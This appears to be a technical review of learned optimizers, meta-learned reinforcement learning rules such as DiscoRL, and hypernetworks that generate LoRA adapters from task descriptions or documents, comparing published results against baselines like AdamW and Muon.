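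Thérien and colleagues meta-trained small_fc and VeLO's architecture with and without this scaling, on image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, each trained for 1,000 steps. Meta-training the scaled small_fc took 100 GPU-hours. On wider versions of the same classifiers, the unscaled small_fc diverged above a width of 2,048, while the scaled one reached lower losses as width increased.

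Thérien and colleagues then ranked six optimizers on the widest models for five tasks, including language modelling. After 5,000 steps, the scaled small_fc had an average rank of 1.6 and the unscaled one 5.2. AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step), averaged 3.8. But they had tuned AdamW at width 1,024 and did not retune it for wider models, although its best learning rate depends on width. Adam with μP scaling, a fairer comparison, averaged 2.6.

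The scaled optimizers also trained networks with 16 layers instead of three and stayed stable over runs of 25,000 steps. μP does not predict either result, and Thérien and colleagues suspect that steadier activations are the reason. On a longer run in *PyLO*'s image test, however, the scaled small_fc diverged after 65,000 of 150,000 steps, with a peak accuracy of 62%. With a hand-designed schedule that gradually lowered the learning rate, it finished the run and reached 71%, still below Adam's 77%. At ICLR 2026, Thérien and colleagues also acknowledged that the original VeLO does better on tasks unlike those used to meta-train μLO, so correct scaling solves the problem of width but does not replace meta-training on varied tasks.

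### Muon and Celo2

Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is now the hardest optimizer for learned optimizers to beat. Unlike Adam, which handles every weight separately, Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and orthogonalizes the running average of its gradients. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Orthogonalization keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so rare directions with weak gradients also get a substantial update.

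Muon does this with the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplications. It scales the matrix X to a total size of 1 and then repeats the following step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315

Each repetition turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. If a matrix has two directions with singular values 1 and 0.1, five repetitions bring them to about 0.70 and 0.71, so both directions count about equally. Muon is used alongside Adam, which updates the embeddings, the table of vectors that represents a language model's vocabulary.

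Moudgil and colleagues built the same operation into Celo2. At each step, Celo2 updates its running averages and gives every weight's features to a small network with two layers of eight units. This network outputs only a direction d, without the magnitude m of small_fc. Celo2 then orthogonalizes the resulting matrix D and divides it by its root mean square, so that the network has no influence on the overall size of the update:

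W ← W − η · O / rms(O) − ηαW, with O = NewtonSchulz(D)

With Celo2, the user chooses the learning rate η, its schedule and the weight decay α. Celo2 therefore requires tuning, which VeLO was designed to avoid. Moudgil and colleagues argue that leaving these choices to the user is why Celo2 carries over to large models. Their previous optimizer, Celo, learned the schedule itself and failed on large tasks.

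Their tests support the simpler design. On a language model with 30 million parameters, using a version of the optimizer without orthogonalization, the validation loss was 3.81 without a magnitude output and 3.90 with one. Skipping the division by the root mean square raised the loss to 3.96. Randomly rescaling the trained networks' weights during meta-training, which exposes the optimizer to a wider range of gradients, had the largest effect. Without it, the loss was 4.42.

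Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours and covered only four tasks, all with 8 by 8 pixel images. The optimizer still trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO, though the model was about a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. Celo2 also stayed stable on an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, and roughly matched AdamW on Atari games, where VeLO stalled. It therefore made progress on all four axes with a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training compute.

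Celo2 did less well against Muon, ending at a loss of 3.368 on a language model with 124 million parameters, compared with Muon's 3.356. Moudgil and colleagues then gave Celo2 the same size multiplier as Muon, 0.2, and its loss fell to 3.3559, compared with Muon's 3.3564. A different random seed could easily reverse a difference this small. In this version, the only difference between the optimizers is that Celo2 orthogonalizes a learned update and Muon orthogonalizes a plain running average. On this task, the learned network therefore added almost nothing to the final result, although Celo2 was ahead for most of the run.

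### Longer runs and an expert to imitate

Huang and colleagues kept the architecture of Celo2 and changed how it is meta-trained. After each run, their method, ELO, saves the model in a resume buffer at the point where its loss was lowest, just before progress stopped or training diverged. The next run starts from the saved model with 80% probability, and otherwise from random weights. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but a run can continue from an earlier one, and at the highest probability tested, 90%, training reached step 91,221.

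An optimizer that has barely begun meta-training makes large errors in these later stages, and the resulting meta-gradients are very noisy. ELO therefore makes the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed "expert" at first. Both propose an update, Δ_L for the learned optimizer and Δ_E for the expert, and the imitation loss measures how far they differ in direction and in length:

L_imitate = 0.7 · [1 − cos(Δ_E, Δ_L)] + 0.3 · | ‖Δ_E‖ − ‖Δ_L‖ |

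At the start of meta-training, only the expert's update changes the model, and the learned optimizer is scored only on how well it imitates the expert. ELO then gradually shifts the weight from the expert's update to the learned one, and from imitation to the task loss. By the end the expert has no influence, so the learned optimizer can surpass it. When Huang and colleagues used the buffer without an expert, meta-training became unstable. An expert without the buffer worked well, and the two together worked best. Adam was the best expert for small_fc and Muon was the best for Celo2, probably because small_fc lacks the matrix operations it would need to imitate Muon.

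Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took less than seven GPU-hours. The resulting optimizer beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW and clearly improved on the original Celo2, but Muon reached a lower loss. Huang and colleagues conclude that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest that scaling rules like μP, or meta-training on more than four tiny tasks, could help.

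ELO also did well on images. A vision transformer reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% with AdamW and 75.9% with the original Celo2. Accuracy with small_fc rose from 32.1% to 75.2%. To get these results, however, the learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation, the random distortion of training images that discourages a model from memorizing them. They did best with six random operations per image and overfitted with four, the best setting for AdamW.

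Huang and colleagues chose the best augmentation for each optimizer. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that people cannot swap one optimizer for another and keep the rest of their training setup the same. The comparison also shows that the choice of optimizer can change how a model behaves on new data, which matters for the goals the model ends up with.

### Recombining old gradients

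Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, take a different approach to long runs. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate periods, covering the latest gradient, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. With each period twice as long as the last, 17 averages cover 131,071 steps. A small transformer compares the averages for a group of up to 256 weights and gives each average a coefficient. The update is their weighted sum:

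Δθ = −Σₕ αₕSₕ

where Sₕ is the average for period h and αₕ its coefficient. The network has 37,389 parameters, far more than small_fc, but it chooses only a few numbers per group instead of one for each weight.

Choi and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer for 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters, then used it to train two small language models for up to 100,000 steps. Validation loss was 3.46 against Adam's 3.81 on the BERT-type model and 4.25 against 4.27 on the GPT-type model. In both cases, however, Adam trained the embeddings and the output layer, which probably contain more than nine-tenths of the weights in a model with two layers of width 128. When the learned optimizer trained all the weights, its loss was higher than Adam's on both models, at 3.89 against 3.82 and 4.30 against 4.27.

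Adam also ran at its default learning rate throughout, which makes it a weak baseline. The results are good evidence that the learned optimizer can handle long runs, but they don't show how it would perform on large models. The learned optimizer also stored 466 megabytes of state for the GPT model, compared with 55 for Adam, and each training step took 2.3 times as long.

### What a fair comparison needs

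These results depend heavily on the baseline optimizer and on the unit of measurement. An optimizer with well-chosen settings can easily beat one with default settings, so both should be allowed the same amount of tuning, and the compute used for it should count. By this standard, VeLO's results on small tasks are better than they look, because VeLO had one run and Adam had 15. Celo2 lacks this advantage because its users have to search for a learning rate, as they would with AdamW, so it has to produce a better model to be worth using.

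Comparisons should also use wall-clock time, since learned optimizers take longer per step. *PyLO* includes these measurements for its fastest code:

| Optimizer | Time to compute the update, 355M-parameter model on one GPU | Whole training step, 125M-parameter model on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 20 ms | 96 ms |
| Muon | Not given | 98 ms |
| small_fc | 319 ms | 105 ms |
| VeLO | 284 ms | 109 ms |

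On one GPU, the rest of the training step takes 590 milliseconds, so a full step takes 43% longer with VeLO than with Adam. To match Adam's total training time, VeLO has to reach the same loss in 30% fewer steps. In the other test, four GPUs divide the weights among themselves, and each computes only part of the update. VeLO's steps are then 13% longer than Adam's, so 12% fewer steps would be enough. Larger batches reduce the difference further. A full step with Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long as with Adam. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this to orthogonalization, since the version without it is as fast as Adam.

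The choice of baseline matters most. Celo2 and its ELO version look clearly better than AdamW at every size tested, but Celo2's lead over Muon is negligible at 124 million parameters, and the ELO version falls behind Muon at 1.3 billion. A claim that a learned optimizer is better than hand-designed ones therefore needs a comparison with a tuned Muon, preferably at several model sizes, because the ranking can change with scale.

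### How much is still learned

Much of the progress since VeLO has come from putting hand-designed parts back in. VeLO learned its step sizes, its schedule and its update directions. Celo2 uses a hand-designed schedule, orthogonalization and normalization, and trains the embeddings with Adam. μLO relies on a scaling rule that researchers derived mathematically, and ELO uses Muon as a teacher. Moudgil and colleagues found that orthogonalization and using Adam for some parameters each improved the results, even when added only after meta-training.

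The learned part is still useful, however. Celo2 trained a 124-million-parameter model stably even without orthogonalization or Adam. ELO improved Celo2 at every size without changing its architecture, so that gain came entirely from better meta-training. The evidence supports a learned component inside a largely hand-designed optimizer, though the advantage over the best alternative so far disappears at around a billion parameters.

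None of these studies reports a frontier model trained with a learned optimizer. The largest model in them has 8 billion parameters, and VeLO failed on it. The largest one trained successfully has 1.3 billion. *PyLO* describes VeLO as seldom used, partly because the original code requires JAX, a less common framework, and partly because each step takes extra time. Moudgil and colleagues hope that later versions of their work will train large general-purpose models. AI companies may use learned optimizers without disclosing it, but the published results give them little reason to prefer one to Muon.

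## Learned training objectives in reinforcement learning

A learned optimizer changes how a model's weights are updated, but people still choose the loss that the updates are meant to reduce. In supervised training, the loss is often easy to specify because the data include the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, without being given correct answers. Researchers have to devise a rule that turns this experience into a training objective, or a trainer can learn the rule instead.

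### Rewards, values and targets

In reinforcement learning, the model is called an agent and acts in an environment such as a video game. At each step it observes a state s and picks an action a, and its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action. The environment gives rewards, such as points, and training aims to raise the return, which is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward can come long after the actions that led to it, so most algorithms also train the agent to predict value, the return it can expect from a given state.

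These predictions need targets too. Suppose an agent predicts a value of 5, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose value it predicts to be 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the usual target for the first prediction is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so training moves the 5 towards 8.2. This is called bootstrapping because the agent uses one prediction to correct another. People decided both that agents should predict value and how to compute the target.

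*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) uses a neural network to determine both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. Under the resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy and 30 numbers with no preset meaning. An LSTM reads a stretch of the agent's experience from the last step back to the first, then outputs targets for the 30 numbers and a signal that raises or lowers the probability of the action taken. The LSTM receives the rewards and the agent's outputs but not its observations, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

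The researchers meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds. The 30 numbers came to encode value. A small network could recover the true values from them almost as accurately as from a standard value prediction, and could also recover values for shorter horizons, which the standard prediction did not capture. LPG then trained agents to superhuman scores on 14 Atari games, but it performed worse overall than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm.

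### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* (2025), scaled up this approach. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of their article, lists five outputs for each agent. Three have a fixed meaning: the policy π, a value q for each action, and an auxiliary prediction p about the policy. The other two, y and z, are lists of numbers with no preset meaning; y depends only on the observation, while z also depends on the action.

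A second network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs, the rewards, and markers for the end of an episode. It outputs targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ, and the agent's loss measures how far its outputs are from them:

L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

D is a distance between probability distributions, similar to the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ π̂ log(π̂/π). L_aux is the loss for q and p, whose targets people defined. If the agent goes left or right with equal probability and the meta-network's target is 80% left, the policy term is about 0.19. Gradient descent on the agent's weights then makes left more likely, and the term reaches zero when the policy matches the target.

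The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets teach nothing useful. To improve it, Oh and colleagues ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all learning from the same meta-network. They then estimated how a change in the meta-network's weights η would affect the agents' return J:

∇_η J ≈ E[ (∇_η θ)(∇_θ J) ]

The first factor describes how η affected the agent's weights θ, and the second describes how those weights affect the return. Suppose raising one meta-network weight by 0.01 would have raised one agent weight by 0.001, a rate of 0.1, and that the return rises by 5 per unit of that agent weight. The product of these rates, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, is added to the meta-gradient and favors raising the meta-network weight. After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

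The first factor takes a lot of computation because it requires backpropagating through the agent's own gradient steps. As with learned optimizers, researchers usually backpropagate through only a short window of steps, which misses an update's later effects. Standard software also stores the intermediate results of every inner backward pass. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) used the symmetry of the matrix of second derivatives to rearrange the calculation and avoid storing them. This cut the memory for intermediate results by up to 95% and running time by up to 25% without changing the computed result. DiscoRL used this method.

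### What is learned and what is not

DiscoRL replaces only part of a reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Part of training | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reward | The environment |
| Agent's architecture and list of outputs | People |
| Targets for the policy and for y and z | The meta-network |
| Targets for q and p | People |
| Distance between outputs and targets | People |
| Changes to the agent's weights | Gradient descent with a hand-designed optimizer |
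| Procedure for improving the meta-network | People |

The meta-network determines what the agent learns from each experience. Given the same game with the same rewards, one meta-network could make an action more likely while another made it less likely. But meta-training favors whichever targets lead to more reward, so it doesn't correct a badly chosen reward. Separately, a high return doesn't establish what goal the agent has acquired.

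### Results on familiar and unfamiliar games

Oh and colleagues discovered their first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. According to *Paper Notes*, new agents trained with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, higher than any published hand-designed rule. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, and Atari scores are conventionally scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1. Disco57 also needed less computing time than MuZero, a strong hand-designed system. The score doesn't show how well the rule generalizes, because the researchers discovered it on these same games.

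Other benchmarks test that better. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without using rewards or subtasks designed for the game. Oh and colleagues report that the rule works for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used to discover it.

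The second rule, Disco103, was discovered using the Atari games plus ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its gains on ProcGen are unsurprising because ProcGen was used to discover the rule, but Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were not. Disco103 also used almost twice as much compute (2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, against 1,024 for 64 hours), so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of more varied environments from that of more training. LPG had shown a similar pattern. Its agents surpassed humans on more Atari games as the number of toy environments used to discover it grew.

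### What the invented predictions track

In DiscoRL, y and z came to represent more than value. *Paper Notes* describes them as often spiking before important events, such as large rewards. They also carried information about the policy's future entropy, which measures how evenly the agent would spread its probability over the available actions. They depended on different parts of the observation than the policy and the value prediction did. When the researchers altered an agent's later predictions, the meta-network's current targets changed strongly, so the rule had developed a form of bootstrapping.

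LPG's predictions came to encode value. The difference probably arose because LPG agents had no other value prediction, whereas DiscoRL agents already had q, so y and z could encode something else. Nobody fully knows what each number represents.

### A small independent test

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) repeated the discovery procedure with about 225 million agent steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. Each game consisted of three random neural networks, one that determined how a list of 32 numbers changed after each action and two that determined the reward. Gaspard kept 16 games on which an ordinary algorithm could learn to beat simple repeated actions.

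The resulting rule outperformed the random initial rule on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people. It did worse than DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that learns action values, on all six of those. Its results also varied widely between agents. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents trained with it scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297, while the other two scored 19 and 34, below agents trained with the random initial rule.

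Gaspard tested Disco103 on the same six games. It beat DQN on two, Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), though the Seaquest difference is small relative to the variation between agents. On Breakout it scored 1.55 against DQN's 9.18, barely above the untrained rule's 1.42. DeepMind had included all the Atari games when it discovered Disco103, but it used large agents that learned from images. Gaspard used small agents that read the console's memory, and trained them for only 4 million decisions. The results don't contradict DeepMind's, but they show that a discovered rule can lose its advantage when agents are much smaller and train for much less time.

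### Other ways to find a rule

Goldie and colleagues compared meta-training a neural network with three other ways to find a learning rule, using several learned components for reinforcement learning. The first was to distil the meta-trained network into another of the same size or half the width. The second was to fit a formula to the network's behaviour. In the third, a language model, o3-mini, wrote new rules as code, starting from a hand-designed rule and given the scores of earlier attempts.

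The best method depended on the rule's inputs. For the seven-input penalty in Learned Policy Optimisation, the language model's rules did worst in the meta-training environments but best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to the hand-designed original. The language model was also clearly best on a simple optimizer with eight inputs. On OPEN, a learned optimizer with many more inputs, both the language model and the fitted formulas failed badly. When the language model started from Adam for a recurrent version of OPEN, it did better than the neural network in new environments, but its best rule was almost a copy of Adam.

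Goldie and colleagues couldn't give the language model a starting point for LPG because they had no hand-designed rule with a similar form. Distillation improved LPG's average score in new environments, though only the smaller student was clearly better. Distillation takes little compute because the student learns from synthetic inputs and needs no further interaction with an environment.

Goldie and colleagues conclude that directly meta-training a network is the most scalable method, while language models find readable rules with far fewer trials. However, they meta-trained each rule only once. They also used o3-mini, which is much weaker than current models, so current models may not fail with many inputs as it did. A good starting point still helps. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning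 algorithm for language models, and tested 64 candidate algorithms. Some of the mechanisms it found substantially improved results on mathematical benchmarks.

### Partners that also learn

In 2020, Oh and colleagues warned that a learned rule could absorb unintended biases from its training environments. Disco103 was trained in environments where only one agent learns. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested it on cooperative tasks with a partner that learns at the same time, so every change in one agent alters what the other experiences. They compared it mainly with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for groups of agents.

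A team's score can hide what each member has learned. Let J(F, P) be the score of agent F with partner P, and let the subscripts 0 and T mean before and after training. The team's gain then splits into three parts:

J(F_T, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀) = [J(F_T, P₀) − J(F₀, P₀)] + [J(F₀, P_T) − J(F₀, P₀)] + joint gain

The first bracket measures the agent's own improvement, and the second measures its partner's. The joint gain appears only when both trained agents play together. In a task where simulated robots had to reach separate goals, the Disco103 team gained 1.07 points after short training, but the first bracket was −0.12, meaning the agent had become slightly worse with its original partner.

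MAPPO agents' scores with their own partners overstated how well they worked with unfamiliar ones. When robots had to fly in formation and shelter each other from wind, MAPPO agents gained 1.46 points with their own partners but only 0.25 with ten unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents gained 1.45 with their own partners and 0.80 with unfamiliar ones. In Overcooked, a cooking game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for MAPPO, and collided with them less than half as often.

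After longer training on the navigation task, about a million steps, Disco103 earned a higher return than MAPPO (1.83 against 1.74), but its teams completed the task only 68% of the time, compared with 95% for MAPPO. With unfamiliar partners, the completion rates were 46% for Disco103 and 95% for MAPPO. Luo and Li attribute Disco103's combination of higher return and lower completion to compromises in which the robots get closer to their goals without all reaching them.

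Disco103's completion rate with unfamiliar partners rose to 56% when its training partner learned in a separate copy of the environment and so could not adapt to Disco103. In the wind task, the same separation made Disco103 learn much worse, and the harm grew as Luo and Li strengthened the sheltering effect. They also continued meta-training the rule itself alongside learning partners. Training partners the same way in this phase as in later use did not reliably improve results in either navigation or Overcooked.

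## Hypernetworks that produce weights in one forward pass

A hypernetwork takes in a description of what a target network should do and outputs that network's weights, or a change to them, in a single forward pass. Learned optimizers and learned objectives, by contrast, still take a model through thousands of gradient steps.

### How a hypernetwork learns

A hypernetwork h with weights φ computes

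θ = h(z; φ)

where θ stands for the weights of the target network and z for a code, a list of numbers that describes a task, a layer, an architecture or a document. Training a hypernetwork doesn't require examples of good weights. The target network runs on some data with the weights it has received, and backpropagation carries the gradient of its loss L through θ to φ:

∇_φ L = (∂θ/∂φ)ᵀ ∇_θ L

The hypernetwork computes θ afresh each time as an intermediate result, and the optimizer changes only φ. Conventional training would use ∇_θ L to change θ directly.

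The one-weight network that multiplies its input by w can illustrate how a hypernetwork is trained. Task A has the code 1 and requires an output of 9 for an input of 3, so its best weight is 3. Task B has the code 2 and requires 18 for the same input, so its best weight is 6. The hypernetwork has a single weight φ and outputs w = φz, where z is the task's code. At φ = 2, it gives the two tasks weights of 2 and 4, with squared-error losses of 9 and 36. The gradients with respect to w are −18 and −36. Multiplying each by its task's code gives −18 and −72, which add up to a gradient of −90 with respect to φ. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves φ to 2.9, and the losses fall to 0.09 and 0.36.

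A third task with the code 3 gets a weight of 8.7 without any training. This is nearly right if the task needs a weight of 9 and badly wrong if it needs 2. A hypernetwork is useful for new tasks only when they follow the pattern of the tasks it was trained on.

### The size problem

The simplest hypernetwork is a single linear layer, but it would be far too large if it had to produce a language model's full weight matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A linear layer needs one weight for every pair of input and output, so producing this matrix from a code of 1,000 numbers takes about 16.8 billion weights. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 65,536 numbers, so producing it from the same code takes only about 65.5 million weights.

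That is 256 times fewer, but producing adapters for a language model with 32 layers and seven such matrices in each would still take 14.7 billion weights. Output layers also hold most of the weights in working systems. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, used one hypernetwork with about 624 million weights, of which only 0.8 million were in a transformer layer that read the input. Their widest hypernetwork had 2.5 billion weights and produced adapters for a model with 1.5 billion.

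One way to reduce the number of weights is to add a narrow middle layer. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues do this in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), reducing the code to a short list of coefficients before expanding it into an adapter. With 32 coefficients, the example above would need about 2.1 million weights instead of 65.5 million, but every adapter matrix would have to be a mixture of a few learned patterns. Another way is to generate the weights in pieces and reuse the same output layer for each, as Ha and colleagues did in 2016.

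### Predicting weights for unseen architectures

The hypernetwork of Ha and colleagues produced weights for only one network, a digit classifier. Graph hypernetworks can produce weights for many networks because they take the architecture as input. In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021) represented a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as convolutions, and whose edges show how data flow between them. A graph neural network passes information along the edges, so that each node's vector reflects the operations around it. A decoder then turns each vector into the weights for its node's operation. They trained this system on a million architectures, using the target networks' loss on an image dataset.

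The hypernetwork predicted all 24 million weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier outside its training collection, in under a second. The resulting network correctly classified 60% of the images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, where conventional training reaches well over 90%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best networks with predicted weights had the correct label among their top five guesses for nearly 50% of images, compared with over 90% for a trained ResNet-50. The predicted weights are far better than random ones, but not accurate enough to replace trained ones. Each hypernetwork also worked only for the dataset it was trained on.

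Work on language models takes the opposite approach. The architecture and most of the weights stay fixed, and the hypernetwork generates only an adapter.

### Text-to-LoRA

*Text-to-LoRA* (2025), by Charakorn, Cetin, Tang and Lange of Sakana AI, generates an adapter from a short description of a task, such as solving school mathematics problems. A text encoder turns the description into a vector. A fully connected network combines this vector with learned vectors for the layer and the matrix type, and outputs the adapter for that matrix. Using the same network for every matrix keeps it small.

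Charakorn and his co-authors trained it in two ways. The first, reconstruction, starts with a library of adapters that people have already fine-tuned, one per task. If Δᵢ is the adapter for task i and zᵢ its description, the loss is the difference between the generated adapter and the existing one:

L = Σᵢ | h(zᵢ; φ) − Δᵢ |

The second, supervised fine-tuning, attaches the generated adapter to the frozen language model, runs the model on examples of the task, and backpropagates the loss on the correct answers into φ.

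A hypernetwork trained to reconstruct nine fine-tuned adapters generated versions that matched the originals on benchmarks. But this method generalized poorly to new tasks, because fine-tuning can produce very different weights for similar tasks, which leaves little pattern for the hypernetwork to learn. Training the hypernetwork with supervised fine-tuning instead allows any adapter that produces correct answers, and it generated useful adapters for tasks outside the training data.

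### How Doc-to-LoRA learns context distillation

Storing a document's contents in a model's weights is harder than adapting the model to a task description, which is short and mostly activates abilities the model already has. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, February 2026) addresses this with a hypernetwork that reads a document and outputs an adapter, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

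The method builds on context distillation, in which one language model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a document c and a question x. The student sees only the question, and gradient descent changes its weights until its answers match the teacher's. This takes a separate training run for every document. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains one hypernetwork across many documents:

minimize over φ: E [ KL( p(y | x, c; θ₀) ‖ p(y | x; θ₀ + h(c; φ)) ) ]

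Here θ₀ is the frozen weights of the language model, y is the answer, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million passages, mostly from educational web pages. A larger model wrote ten questions for each web passage, and the language model itself, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, answered them with the passage in its context.

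To produce an adapter, Doc-to-LoRA runs the frozen language model over the document and collects its internal activations at every layer. Eight learned queries then attend to these activations and produce eight vectors for each layer, however long the document is. Each vector becomes one row of the matrix A and one column of B, giving an adapter of rank 8. For a long document, it processes chunks separately and stacks the results, so four chunks give a rank of 32.

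In a synthetic test of stacking, the hypernetwork learned to store a four-digit number hidden in texts of up to 256 tokens. It still recovered the number almost perfectly from texts of about 40,000 tokens, five times what the language model can read at once. For a text of 128,000 tokens, answering from the prompt took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while using the adapter took less than 50 megabytes.

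Real questions are harder for Doc-to-LoRA. On SQuAD, a test of reading short passages, it reached about 81% of the score that the same model gets with the passage in its prompt. On a sample of 100 questions, it reached 87% and needed less than 0.1 seconds per passage. Ordinary context distillation with 100 practice questions reached 65% after more than ten minutes per passage. Context distillation reached 99% when it trained on the test question itself, which isn't an option in practice but shows that an adapter can hold the information.

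Doc-to-LoRA's results on long documents were mixed. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where answers combine several facts, it reached 86% of the score the language model gets with the text in its prompt. It reached 53% on questions about scientific papers and only 48% on MultiFieldQA, where distillation with 25 practice questions reached 53%. With Mistral 7B as the language model, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor distillation scored much higher on long documents than the model did with no document.

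The adapters can also interfere with the model's existing knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues replaced the passages with a one-line assistant prompt, the model's score on SQuAD questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because its training included no unrelated questions.

### SHINE and a comparison on equal terms

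SHINE, published by Yewei Liu and colleagues the same month, reads the document differently. According to Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, it appends learned memory tokens to the text and trains an extra adapter on the language model while it reads. A transformer takes the memory tokens' activations from every layer and exchanges information between layers and tokens. SHINE then cuts the transformer's output directly into slices of the new adapter, which avoids the huge output layer. It trains on the correct next token instead of a teacher's probabilities.

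Zhong and colleagues retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on the same data and language model (Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters) as their own hypernetwork, CLIK, which also generates all parts of the adapter jointly. They compared the three with methods that keep the document in the prompt. Most of these methods cache the model's intermediate results for the document, so the model processes the text only once. SnapKV shrinks this cache by keeping only the entries that matter most for the current question.

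| Method | Average F1 on six question-answering tests | Correct answers about altered facts | Storage for a 2,048-token document | Time to process the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, full cache | 50.4 | 93.8% | 288 MiB | 182 ms |
| Text in the prompt, SnapKV | 39.4 | Not tested | 36 MiB | 183 ms |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 72.5% | 40.5 MiB | 427 ms |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 53.2% | 40.5 MiB | 259 ms |
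| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 43.2% | 40.5 MiB | 282 ms |
| No document | 16.8 | 0.4% | None | None |

F1 rewards answers that contain the right words and few others. Doc-to-LoRA scored below the model with no document mainly because its answers were long. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the correct words, compared with 90% for the model with the text in its prompt. Charakorn and colleagues had used training questions that included instructions to answer briefly. Zhong and colleagues left those instructions out, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sets of results.

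The test with altered facts is less sensitive to style. It uses two copies of a passage that differ in one invented name or date, so the model can answer correctly only if the adapter stores that detail. Even CLIK missed more than a quarter of these questions, while the model with the text in its prompt missed 6%. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, the model followed the passage 85% of the time with the text in its prompt, 56% with CLIK and 38% with Doc-to-LoRA.

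The adapters also have no clear speed advantage for a single user. Once either system has processed a document, the first word of an answer takes about 3.5 milliseconds with an adapter and 3.7 with a full cache. The adapters' main advantage is that they use less memory, which lets a server handle many documents at once. With 32 different documents, CLIK generated 8,300 tokens per second and the full cache 5,200. SnapKV generated 9,000, needs slightly less storage than CLIK and scored nine points higher, but it has to process the document again for each new question.

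CLIK outperforms the other hypernetworks, apparently because it coordinates the parts of the adapter. When Zhong and colleagues removed the attention between those parts and kept CLIK about the same size, its average F1 fell from 30.0 to 11.4. Enlarging Doc-to-LoRA to CLIK's size left its score almost unchanged at 13.7. However, CLIK took 39,100 GPU-hours to train, three times as many as Doc-to-LoRA.

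### Skills instead of facts

Generated adapters have done better with procedures than with facts. *LatentSkill* (2026) uses SHINE's architecture to turn written instructions for a type of task, called skills, into adapters for a language-model agent. On unfamiliar scenes in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent succeeded 69.4% of the time with a generated adapter and 56.0% with the same skill in its prompt. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same example games gave 51.5%, fine-tuning a separate adapter for each skill gave 50.0%, and Text-to-LoRA gave 47.8%.

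The hypernetwork outperformed both prompting and fine-tuning, but it had training that the other models lacked. The prompted model had no practice at the game, while the hypernetwork had learned from 237 complete games played by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. The fine-tuned models learned from the same games but did not have the hypernetwork's earlier training on about 171,000 skill documents. The games also covered only five skills, so much of the gain may come from practice at ALFWorld rather than an ability to turn any new skill into weights.

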